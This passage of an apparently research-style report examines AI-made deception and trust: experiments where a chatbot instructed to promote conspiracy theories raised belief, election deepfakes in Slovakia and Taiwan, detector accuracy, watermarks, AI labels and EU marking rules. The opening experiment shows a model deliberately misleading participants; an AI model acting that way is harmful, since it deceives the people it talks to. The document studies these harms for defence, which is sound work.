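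People rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that argued against the theory. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after the misleading one. The developer's choices made a large difference. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but remained about as good at lowering it. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

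All the participants were unsure about their theory at the start, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100. This allowed a fair comparison between arguing for and against the theory, but it makes the results less informative about people with firm beliefs.

The correction at the end of the experiment is the most direct evidence on whether distrust makes people vulnerable. Costello and colleagues told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each of its false claims. In the experiment with the unguarded model, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. At least in these conditions, people did not keep believing what the AI had told them.

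Those conditions were unusually favorable for a correction, though. The correction came minutes after the false claims, addressed each one, and came from the same kind of chatbot that participants had just learned to trust more. A real-world correction might come weeks later from a health ministry the person has distrusted for years, and many people would never see it. The experiment shows that people will accept a correction from a source they are willing to hear, but not whether distrustful people accept fewer corrections from institutions, which is what would make distrust a weakness.

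### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would run the same AI conversation in many countries with different levels of trust. Researchers would need about 60 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .35 between a country's trust and its average shift in belief. The correlation between inequality and conspiracy belief in the older surveys was about that strong. Detecting a correlation of .5 would take about 30 countries.

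Each national estimate would also need to be fairly precise. The Canadian estimate in the table above is based on 766 people and could be off by about 2.5 points in either direction. With 1,000 participants in each of 60 countries, the study would need 60,000 people, which is fewer than the number of responses Hackenburg and colleagues collected in the United Kingdom alone. The main obstacles would be translating the conversations and recruiting people who don't normally join online panels.

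Before the conversation, participants would answer questions about their trust in institutions, in other people and in AI, because each kind of trust could have a different effect. The claim would have to be false, harmless and new to everyone, so that no country started out with more believers, as Country B did in the earlier example.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to receive a correction from a government agency, one from a local doctor, or none until the end of the study. A month later, they would ask about the claim again and then tell everyone the truth. These steps would require more than 1,000 people per country, but without them the study could miss the harm that distrust causes after the conversation ends.

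If the results showed that distrustful people believed the claim more than their trusting neighbors did, distrust would make individuals more vulnerable wherever they lived. If people with the same level of trust believed it more when they lived in a distrustful country, the country's conditions would also be amplifying the harm. As a first step, researchers could add a few questions about institutional trust to the next large experiment in a single country, which could test the first comparison at almost no extra cost.

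## Which countries have withstood AI-made deception, and why?

Taiwan has the best claim to have withstood AI-made deception, in its January 2024 presidential election. Slovakia is the usual example of a country that failed, because a fake recording of a party leader spread two days before its September 2023 election, but the evidence that the recording decided the vote is weak. Trust in the news does not explain the difference well either, since international surveys find that only about three in ten people in each country trust it. Researchers have also tried to score countries' resilience from national statistics, with mixed results.

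### Scoring countries in advance

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, listed seven national conditions that should limit the reach of false stories and make people who see them less likely to share them. They tested whether these conditions predicted how many people in each country said they had recently come across made-up stories. A negative number in the table means the condition went with fewer such reports, as they expected.

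| Condition expected to help | Why it should help | Link with reported exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High trust in news | Distrustful people turn to dubious alternative sites | −.56 (significant) |
| Little news from social media | Users share stories without checking them | −.62 (significant) |
| Small online market | Made-up stories earn less from advertising | −.41 (significant) |
| Strong public broadcaster | Viewers know more, and commercial rivals improve | −.16 |
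| Little populist rhetoric | Populists attack journalists and spread false claims | −.10 |
| Little polarization | Partisans believe what suits their side | .30 |
| Widely shared news outlets | People who see a false claim also see the correction | .32 |

The study covered 18 Western democracies. Humprecht and her coauthors converted each condition to standard deviations from the average, then used cluster analysis to group countries with similar scores. Canada and 11 countries in northern and western Europe formed a resilient group, while Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a polarized one. The United States was on its own as the most vulnerable, with a huge market, weak public broadcasting and low trust in news. France is missing from these groups.

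The seven conditions accounted for 83% of the differences in reported exposure, but seven predictors are a lot for 17 or 18 countries, and some of them overlap. Trust in news and low polarization, for example, had a correlation of .66. The answers about trust, social media and made-up stories also came from the same survey, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*. Someone who distrusts the news may call more of it made up, so part of the link between trust and reported exposure could come from both questions measuring the same attitude.

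Humprecht and colleagues acknowledge that people who believe a false story also won't report having seen one. When they replaced the survey answers with expert ratings of how much governments and parties spread disinformation, the conditions accounted for only 40% of the differences between countries. Trust in news was no longer significant, but social media use still was. They did not include income inequality, but suggested that others study it as a possible driver.

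### Did the scores predict anything?

A later survey by Humprecht, Esser and colleagues asked people in Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they would like, share or comment on false stories. Americans were more willing to do so, as expected from the 2020 ranking. But most of the factors that made people resilient differed from country to country. Heavy social media use, use of alternative media and support for populist parties mattered across countries, whereas trust in news was linked to less willingness to spread false stories only in the United Kingdom.

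In *Complicating the Resilience Model*, Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022) ran an independent test with 6,068 people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and France in February 2021. They asked whether people had seen misinformation on social media and whether they had ever shared any, even by accident. They also asked which of five false stories about COVID-19 people had heard of. People could answer this last question without recognizing that a story was false.

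Trust in news did not protect people on most of these measures. In all four countries, people with more confidence in the national news media had heard of more false stories. In the United States, the United Kingdom and France, each one-point increase on a five-point confidence scale was associated with roughly 25% higher odds of having shared misinformation. Using the public broadcaster did not help either. Following news organizations on social media was associated with more misinformation on all three measures, although the link with sharing was not significant in the United Kingdom.

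Interest in news may partly explain these results. People who follow the news closely hear about more false stories, sometimes because journalists debunk them, and they share more of everything. People who care about accuracy may also be more willing to admit a mistake. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that trust in news is a poor general predictor than that trust makes people careless.

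The differences between countries only partly matched the ranking. In the United States, 22% of people admitted sharing misinformation, compared with 18% in France and Canada and 12% in the United Kingdom. Boulianne and colleagues suggest treating the British as unusually resilient rather than Americans as unusually vulnerable. The British also came first in the 16-country headline experiment, though they are not an especially trusting public.

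### When the state spreads the falsehoods

The 2020 framework does not account for whether the news outlets people trust are reliable. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* applied the seven conditions to Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, where elected governments had weakened democratic institutions to different degrees. Poland scored highest of the four on trust in news, but its governing party had taken control of the state broadcaster, and by 2022 the country had fallen to 66th in the world for press freedom. The original scoring would count Poles' trust in such outlets as resilience.

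The study therefore added the strength of civil society and political elites' control of the news media (media capture) as conditions. On its index of media capture, where higher scores mean a freer press, Hungary scored 0.10, Poland 0.32, Czechia 0.64 and Slovakia 0.80. With these additions, Hungary became the least resilient of all the countries studied, and Hungary and Poland formed a group of their own. Slovakia was the most resilient of the four.

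The study concludes that high trust combined with a captured press is associated with more exposure to disinformation, but its own regression seems to show the opposite. If the index runs in the same direction there, a one-standard-deviation rise in trust is associated with 0.67 standard deviations less reported exposure where the press is one standard deviation less free than average. Where the press is one standard deviation freer than average, the same rise is associated with almost no change (0.06 standard deviations more).

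This odd result makes sense if people who trust a captured broadcaster fail to notice its falsehoods and so report little exposure to them. The regression also had ten terms for only 20 countries, so none of its estimates is reliable. The argument about captured media rests more on the Polish and Hungarian examples than on these numbers.

Those examples also show that distrust can be useful. In Hungary, 60% of people got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-owned channel that emphasized its independence from the government. In Poland, TVN, another foreign-owned channel critical of the government, had the largest audience of any outlet. Hungarians who distrusted state-aligned media but watched RTL Klub were probably better informed than those who trusted every outlet.

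Established outlets that are not captured also spread false stories. Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz (2024), in *Beyond online disinformation*, compared Austria, Czechia, Finland and Spain on governance, media, news habits, common false narratives and official countermeasures. Austria was in the resilient group in 2020, yet its newspapers and politicians had repeated false claims that migrants were draining the welfare system, and the country fell from 11th to 29th for press freedom between 2017 and 2023. Dragomir and colleagues conclude that Europe-wide strategies do not strengthen every country equally and that each country needs its own assessment.

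National scores can also go out of date quickly. The data that made Slovakia look the most resilient of the four countries ran only to 2020. Within four years, the country had become the standard example of an election damaged by AI, and a new government had closed and replaced its public broadcaster.

### Slovakia, September 2023

On September 28, 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová rigging the coming election. The conversation never took place. The recording was a deepfake, meaning one made or altered with AI to imitate real people. Its makers had added subtitles because the sound was poor.

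*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reconstructs how the video spread. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, posted it on the messaging app Telegram at 12:05, and about 13,000 people saw it there. Around three o'clock, Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his copies drew about 50,000 views. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP began work within an hour and published their findings shortly before ten that evening. By then the police had warned the public. Facebook flagged the video the same day. It drew more than 100,000 views in total.

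Šimečka's party finished second with 18.0% of the vote, about 148,000 votes behind Smer, the party of the pro-Russian politician Robert Fico, which won 22.9%. For the recording to have decided who came first, it would have had to move about 74,000 voters from Šimečka to Fico, or about three for every four of those 100,000 views. An effect that large seems very unlikely, though this calculation leaves out private Telegram groups and chain e-mails, whose reach nobody knows.

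De Nadal and Jančárik's *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) attributes Fico's victory mostly to causes other than deepfakes. Exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, but they probably undercounted distrustful Fico supporters who refused to talk to pollsters. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. The war in Ukraine had raised worries about energy and refugees, and almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. Politicians also spread falsehoods without AI. During the campaign, Fico published a video calling Ukrainian soldiers "pure fascists", which drew tens of thousands of interactions and coverage in major news outlets.

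Distrust may have amplified the deepfake's effect in Slovakia, where only 18% of people trusted their government before the election and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. De Nadal and Jančárik say it is hard to imagine better conditions for the deepfake. They also warn against dismissing it, because private messaging hides how far such content spreads and people who distrust the news look for other sources.

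But the same conditions could have limited the recording's effect. Kőváry Sólymos cites a survey in which up to 54% of voters feared election fraud, and Smer and another party had campaigned on the issue. On the day the recording appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to fix the result. The recording therefore repeated what many Slovaks already suspected, and some of the people most willing to believe it probably would not have voted for Šimečka anyway.

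A deepfake can also win votes by bringing out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording galvanized disenchanted voters, though it calls its own analysis speculative. A survey that asked the same Slovaks before and after September 28 whether they intended to vote could have tested this, but none of these accounts reports one.

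### Taiwan, January 2024

Taiwan faced more AI-made content than Slovakia did, over a longer period. In *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*, Hung, Fu and colleagues date the first case to August 2023, when someone e-mailed news outlets a 58-second recording in which the candidate Ko Wen-je appeared to accuse his rival Lai Ching-te of embezzlement. Outside experts could not determine whether it was genuine, but government investigators announced nine days later that it was very probably a deepfake.

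Many more fakes followed in the last month. *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) describes a real television interview with an American congressman that someone had dubbed with an AI voice so that he appeared to endorse Lai. In other videos, computer-generated presenters read out rumors about Lai's supposed mistresses or the "secret history" of the outgoing president. Fact-checkers found 101 fake accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the mistress video. Of these, 98 had first posted in the same four months of 2022.

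Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) reports that on Taiwan's election day, a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party posted a recording in which Terry Gou, a businessman who had left the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. YouTube removed it before it reached a wide audience. Microsoft said this was the first time it had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election.

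Lai won the presidency with 40.1% of the vote, despite being a main target. His win doesn't prove the campaign had no effect, because nobody can say how he would have done without the fakes, and his party lost control of the legislature to the opposition the same day. Analysts at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that tracks Chinese influence, told Taiwan News they found it hard to separate genuine public opinion from manipulation. Hung and colleagues think false stories did little to change political decisions in the short term but affect debate about national identity in the long term. They base this on news reports and fact-checks and did not measure voters' beliefs.

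The most widely seen falsehoods in Taiwan needed little or no AI. After the polls closed, videos claiming to show poll workers cheating drew millions of views on YouTube and TikTok. *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud* (Li, 2024) found that most paired genuine footage with a false explanation, such as a worker taking a stack of ballots out of a black bag. Others exaggerated small errors that staff had already corrected. The rumors faded within a few days.

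The way Taiwan counts votes is a plausible reason it withstood the deception. Poll workers hold up each paper ballot and announce the choice in front of anyone who wants to watch, including observers from rival parties. Fact-checkers could identify the polling station in a video, interview people who had been there and compare the written tallies. Both losing candidates had also conceded on election night. Popular YouTube channels explained the count to young viewers, the group the rumors had reached most.

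This response did not depend on people trusting the government. Taiwan Insight's *Disinformation and Civil Defence* (2024) notes that people with different political views may not believe official corrections, so independent fact-checkers matter more. Similarly, a voter who suspects the ruling party can still believe an observer from the opposition, so open vote counting might protect a country where people distrust the government. I would be more confident if someone other than the fact-checkers had assessed their success, because Li works for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, one of the organizations credited.

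Taiwan's own institutions also spread some of the falsehoods. The story that Lai had an illegitimate child reached the mainstream media in the week of the election, and two politicians repeated it. In 2023, lawmakers had passed penalties of up to seven years in prison for deepfakes meant to influence an election, but Li points out that investigators struggle to find the creators or prove their intent. LSE's *Taiwan's 2024 election results* (2024) argues that outside propaganda is only part of the problem, and that the governments it targets also bear responsibility.

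### The United States, Romania and Moldova

The United States ranked as the most vulnerable country in the 2020 framework, so Chinese AI campaigns there should be a good test. In late 2023, the same group that targeted Taiwan suggested that the US government had deliberately derailed a train in Kentucky. Microsoft also described Chinese AI-generated content about the Maui wildfires, drug use and racial tensions, and found little evidence that any of this had changed opinions. Americans may have resisted the material, or it may have been too poor or too little seen to test them.

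AI played a minor part in the events that led Romania to annul its 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly came first in the first round in November. The Constitutional Court canceled the result in December, after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him. The main allegations concerned networks of accounts, paid influencers and undeclared spending. Nicușor Dan, a centrist, won the new election in May 2025.

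The annulment shows why "withstanding" deception is hard to define. The court may have protected voters from a hidden campaign, but it also canceled millions of genuine votes, which could make distrustful citizens more suspicious. If an operation aims to discredit elections, even a firm response may partly serve that aim.

Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, officials accused Russia of buying votes and funding online propaganda, some of it written with AI. The governing pro-European party kept its majority. Police raids, party bans, support from the European Union and votes from Moldovans abroad could all have contributed, so the result is weak evidence that voters resisted AI-written articles.

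### Why these cases can't show that trust made the difference

The table compares the five cases. The Gini coefficients are approximate.

| Case | Trust | Gini | AI-made content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia, 2023 | Very low in government, low in news | Mid-20s | One prominent fake recording | The party attacked came second |
| Taiwan, 2024 | Low in news | About 34 | Fake audio, dubbed video, virtual presenters | The party attacked kept the presidency but lost the legislature |
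| United States, 2023 | Low in government and news | About 41 | Posts about disasters and social divisions | Little evidence of changed opinions |
| Romania, 2024 | Low in political institutions | Low to mid-30s | Minor beside coordinated TikTok accounts | Court annulled the vote |
| Moldova, 2025 | Low in political institutions | Mid-20s | Some AI-written propaganda | The party attacked kept its majority |

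Income inequality does not predict the results. Slovakia and Moldova have the narrowest income gaps of the five countries, yet the party under attack lost in Slovakia and won in Moldova. Trust can't explain the differences because it is low in all five. At most, the cases suggest that a country can withstand deception despite low trust, since Taiwan and Moldova came through reasonably well.

The missing comparison is a high-trust country such as Finland or Denmark. Such a country might have no famous case because its citizens dismiss fakes, because foreign operators rarely target it, or because journalists take less interest when nothing dramatic follows. These explanations have very different implications for the amplification claim, and a list of well-known incidents can't show which is correct.

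The choice of cases also depends on their results. The Slovak recording became famous largely because Šimečka lost. If he had won by a point, observers might have cited the same recording, with the same number of views, as proof of Slovak resilience. Researchers rarely do this kind of study on elections in low-trust countries where the party targeted by a deepfake won easily, so the famous failures probably make such countries seem to fail more often than they do.

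The countries also differ in too many ways for five cases to show which differences matter. Taiwan had years of experience with Chinese propaganda, months of warning and a public vote count. In Slovakia, the fake appeared two days before the vote, during a legal silence period that restricted what the media could say about the election. If Taiwan did better, any of these differences could be the reason. Even the same country might fare differently if a fake appeared two months before the vote instead of two days.

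For a fairer comparison, researchers would choose a set of elections, including some in high-trust countries, before anyone knew the results. They would survey the same voters several times, asking whether they had seen each fake, whether they believed it and whether a correction had reached them. Researchers could then estimate exposure and belief separately for each country, and they would count the fakes that failed as carefully as the ones that made the news.

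## How much of the harm can detection and labelling prevent?

Detection could prevent much of the harm from AI fraud and fake accounts, but probably little of the harm from AI-written arguments, because these can persuade people who already know that an AI wrote them.

### Classifiers, watermarks and signed records

Developers train a classifier on many genuine and AI-made examples, and it then scores how likely each new item is to be synthetic. It works on finished content and needs no cooperation from whoever made the item, but it gives only a probability.

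A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds while producing content. A language model, for example, can slightly favor certain words in a way that readers don't notice but a matching program can test for. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that an AI made the item, but the lack of one proves little because watermarks can disappear and many generators never add them, as *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) points out.

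Signed records of origin can show where genuine content came from, as well as identify AI content. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it produced the file and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file or the record has changed since. But most genuine files have no such record, so a missing one is no reason for suspicion.

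### Accuracy on unfamiliar fakes

Classifiers usually do well on fakes like those in their training data. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which one common type of classifier correctly classified 83% to 100% of images and 80% to 90% of videos.

Detectors do much worse on fakes from everyday life. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. Freely available detectors lost about half their AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC halved from 0.95 would do no better than guessing. *CivicBench* (2026) tested detectors on political video and found that every one lost accuracy outside its training data.

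The detector in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) recognized more than 92% of genuine videos in all but one test, but it did poorly on fakes from generators that were not in its training data. A fake from a new generator is therefore likely to pass as real. Some detectors do better on unfamiliar videos. The one in *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) was right about 89.4% of the time on a collection of deepfakes from the internet that it had not trained on.

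People are also unreliable at spotting deepfakes. In the studies that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues review, accuracy ranged from chance to 65% for faces and from 58% to 89% for video. In one study, people spotted 71% of the easy video deepfakes but 25% of the very difficult ones. Another study found that people who believed more conspiracy theories were better at spotting deepfake videos, which suggests that suspicion can sometimes help.

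Even a good classifier gives mostly false alarms when synthetic items are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 items are synthetic, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of genuine items. It would flag 90 of the 100 synthetic items and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

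If 20% of the items were synthetic, the same classifier would flag 1,800 synthetic and 400 genuine items, so 82% of its flags would be correct. It therefore works well for checking a batch that already looks suspicious but poorly for scanning everything on a platform.

### What knowing the origin can prevent

How much harm a perfect detector of AI-made content could prevent depends on whether the deception relies on hiding the use of AI.

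| Kind of harm | Does it rely on hiding AI? | What a perfect detector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by a fake colleague on a video call | Yes | Prevent nearly all of it, if the check runs during the call |
| Fake recording of a politician | Yes | Prevent much of it, if the warning comes in time and people believe it |
| Network of fake accounts posting AI text | Partly | Help a platform find and remove the accounts |
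| Genuine footage with a false caption | No | Nothing |
| Open conversation with a persuasive chatbot | No | Almost nothing |

Fraud is the clearest case for detection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that in January 2024, fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to get an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25 million. The fraud depended entirely on the employee believing that the people on screen were real.

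A detector of AI-generated video can't catch a false caption on genuine footage. Even a perfect detector would have passed most of the poll-worker videos that spread after Taiwan's 2024 vote, because the footage was genuine.

Simple editing can also mislead. *Beyond Credibility* describes an experiment in which 802 people saw one of three versions of the same false message from a politician: a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video in a false context. The deepfake and the crude edit both left viewers with a false belief, although viewers did not find either very credible. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes gave some of the 443 participants false memories of invented scandals, but the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text. A propagandist who could no longer post a fake video might therefore mislead people almost as well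 with text.

The persuasion experiments mostly measured effects that don't depend on hiding the use of AI. Participants in the experiments by Lin and Velez and their colleagues already knew they were talking to an AI, so even a perfect detector would have given them no new information. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments did not know, and whether telling them would have made the AI less persuasive depends on how people respond to AI labels.

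### What AI labels change

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favor of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it.

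Labelling written arguments like these, even with perfect detection, would probably remove none of their persuasive effect, or at most about a fifth of it. This may not hold everywhere, because Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which people had weak opinions, and older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes other experiments in which people judged an argument less persuasive when it had an AI label. But people's ratings of a message can differ from its effect on them. In one experiment in the survey, people who learned that an adviser was an AI rated it as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

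Warning people about the purpose of a text seems to work better than telling them that AI wrote it. The purpose warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved the effect of a conversation. No classifier can reliably supply such a warning, because the same model can write both honest and manipulative text.

Labels have more effect on images, probably because people take a photograph as evidence that something happened. In two experiments, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images. Labels of various kinds lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The effect varied with the wording, and in the first experiment "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label had no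 significant effect on people's willingness to share the posts in either experiment.

All of those images were misleading, so the experiments can't show how labels affect honest content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested true and false headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. An AI label lowered people's ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, about equally for true and false headlines, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings even when a person had written the headline.

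If an AI label reduced acceptance of true and false headlines by 2.66 points each, truth discernment would not change, but skepticism bias would rise by about 5 points. That could make beliefs less accurate overall in a public that is already too doubtful. The label seems to reduce acceptance because people mistakenly assume that an AI wrote the entire article. It had no significant effect when Altay and Gilardi explained that the AI had only polished the text or written a first draft.

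A warning may not undo the effect of a fake video, even when viewers believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting that he took a bribe. In their second experiment, viewers rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 after a warning that this video was a deepfake, and −0.29 when background noise hid the confession. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. Some people who said they knew the video was fake still relied on it, though they may have treated it as part of the fictional story rather than as evidence.

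A general reminder that deepfakes exist worked about as well on the fake (0.73), but it also lowered viewers' certainty about a genuine video of the same confession from 2.18 to 1.49. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad impression had largely faded by the end of the week, but a fake released two days before an election could still affect the vote.

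### Does a label need trust?

Labels probably need some trust to work, since most people can't check them. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that a warning did not help viewers see a deepfake's flaws, so they had to take the warning on trust. The paper also raises the concern that people will dismiss such warnings as politically motivated. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which warnings on disputed content had modest effects that depended partly on whether people trusted the source.

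Suppose, with invented numbers, that a label lowers belief in a fake by 10 points among people who trust the label's issuer and has no effect on anyone else. It would lower average belief by 6 points in a country where 60% trust the issuer, and by 2 points where 20% do. Distrust would then increase the harm by making the label less effective, even if the unlabelled fake were equally convincing in both countries.

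AI systems could issue labels instead of governments or newspapers. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found that accuracy labels from ChatGPT strongly affected how people rated headlines. Readers' politics altered this effect, but only slightly relative to its size. AI-issued labels might therefore reach people who distrust institutions but trust AI. No experiment cited here compares labels in high-trust and low-trust countries, so it is unknown how much low trust weakens them.

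### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can call it fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Distrustful people might seem especially likely to accept the excuse.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 Americans, conducted between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians. In most of the experiments, the politician then stayed silent or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents.

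The claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations when made against written reports. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became more favorable. The claims failed to raise support in three of four tests against video. The exception was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents.

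Much of this dividend may predate AI. Claiming that a story was misinformation worked better than apologizing, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly better than simply denying it. These claims didn't lower trust in the media compared with silence, although only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media to begin with. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

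*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that falsely calling genuine video a deepfake can also help a politician. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, alongside a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

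Comparing the deepfake claim with an apology exaggerates what the claim achieves, because the apology admits to being drunk at work. Only about 0.20 of the 1.22 points came from people thinking the video was fake. Schiff and colleagues compared the claim with silence in their video tests, so both results can be right.

Grohmann and colleagues also found that people who trusted the media less were more likely to misjudge the real video as fake. The correlation was −.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. They measured trust after the video, so misjudging it could have lowered people's trust.

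Distrust can also work against a liar who dismisses real evidence as AI-made. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied social media reactions in Sudan after the politician Ardol dismissed a recording as AI-made. Most commenters rejected his explanation. Some thought the inside jokes and local expressions were beyond what AI could produce, and others pointed to his bad reputation. A denial presumably works best when people trust the person making it more than the evidence. Low trust in the news would then raise the liar's dividend and low trust in politicians would lower it, and many distrustful countries have both.

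Detectors can help either side of a dispute over whether a recording is genuine. If each of ten detectors has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a genuine recording, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, and the accused can cite that result. Signed records are more useful because they can provide direct evidence that a recording is genuine. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a military commander on trial at the International Criminal Court could gain a procedural advantage by calling a video fake, even without convincing the judges.

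### Removing content before anyone has to judge it

The best argument for detection is that a platform can act on what it detects without persuading anybody. If the platform removes a fake account before its posts spread, nobody has to recognize the fake, read a label or trust whoever issued it. Removal reduces the number of people exposed, so it cuts the harm by about the same proportion in a distrustful country as in a trusting one. YouTube's early removal of the fake Terry Gou recording in Taiwan worked this way.

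Accounts are also easier to judge than single posts. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an account that posts 20 genuine items would get one flag on average, and the chance of ten or more would be about one in 100 million if the errors were independent. Errors are not fully independent, since a classifier may repeatedly misjudge the same person's style, but ten flags are still far better evidence than one. Platforms can add signals that have nothing to do with AI, such as when the accounts were first active, which was a revealing pattern in the network behind Taiwan's mistress video.

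A system that detects AI-written text would also flag honest people who use AI to translate or tidy their posts, so platforms need evidence of deception as well as evidence of AI use. Platforms can't easily remove private messages, and they may remove posts too late in languages that moderators neglect. Removal may also depend on some trust, because people who already suspect censorship could take a post's removal as proof that it was true.

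### Which marking rules apply now

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains broad marking rules. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, explains that since August 2, 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing directly with certain AI systems and to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. Organizations that use AI to publish deepfakes, or certain text on matters of public interest, must disclose that they used AI.

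Generators on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That deadline has passed, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that the European Commission finalized on June 10, though Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* warns that national authorities may interpret the underlying duties differently.

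The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to limit the spread of illegal synthetic content (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). This supports removal as well as labeling, but misleading political posts are often legal and so fall outside the requirement. China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025, and in 2024 California passed a law on clear disclosures for AI images, video and audio.

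*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) points out that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the machine-readable mark, because most people don't have access to the detectors. Platforms could read the marks and show a label, but that label would have the limits that the experiments found.

Labelling rules also affect only the companies that obey them. A covert operator running its own model has no reason to mark anything. Marks may still make AI content from the main commercial services easier to trace. But if people come to expect a label on AI content, they may take an unmarked fake as genuine. In research on fact-check warnings, false stories without a warning gained credibility because others had one. Altay and Gilardi found no sign of this effect for AI labels in 2023 and 2024, when few people had reason to expect them.

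## What works against false beliefs where trust is low?

Fact-checks and conversations with an AI reduce false beliefs even in countries where many people distrust their institutions, and a school program did the same in India's poorest state. It is harder to say whether these methods work less well on distrustful individuals, because most trials did not ask participants how much they trusted the government, the courts or the press. The main exception is the research on AI conversations, which reduced false beliefs among distrustful people, though less than among others. There seems to be less evidence on changing institutions themselves, and those studies tend to measure trust but not belief.

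### Prompts and tips

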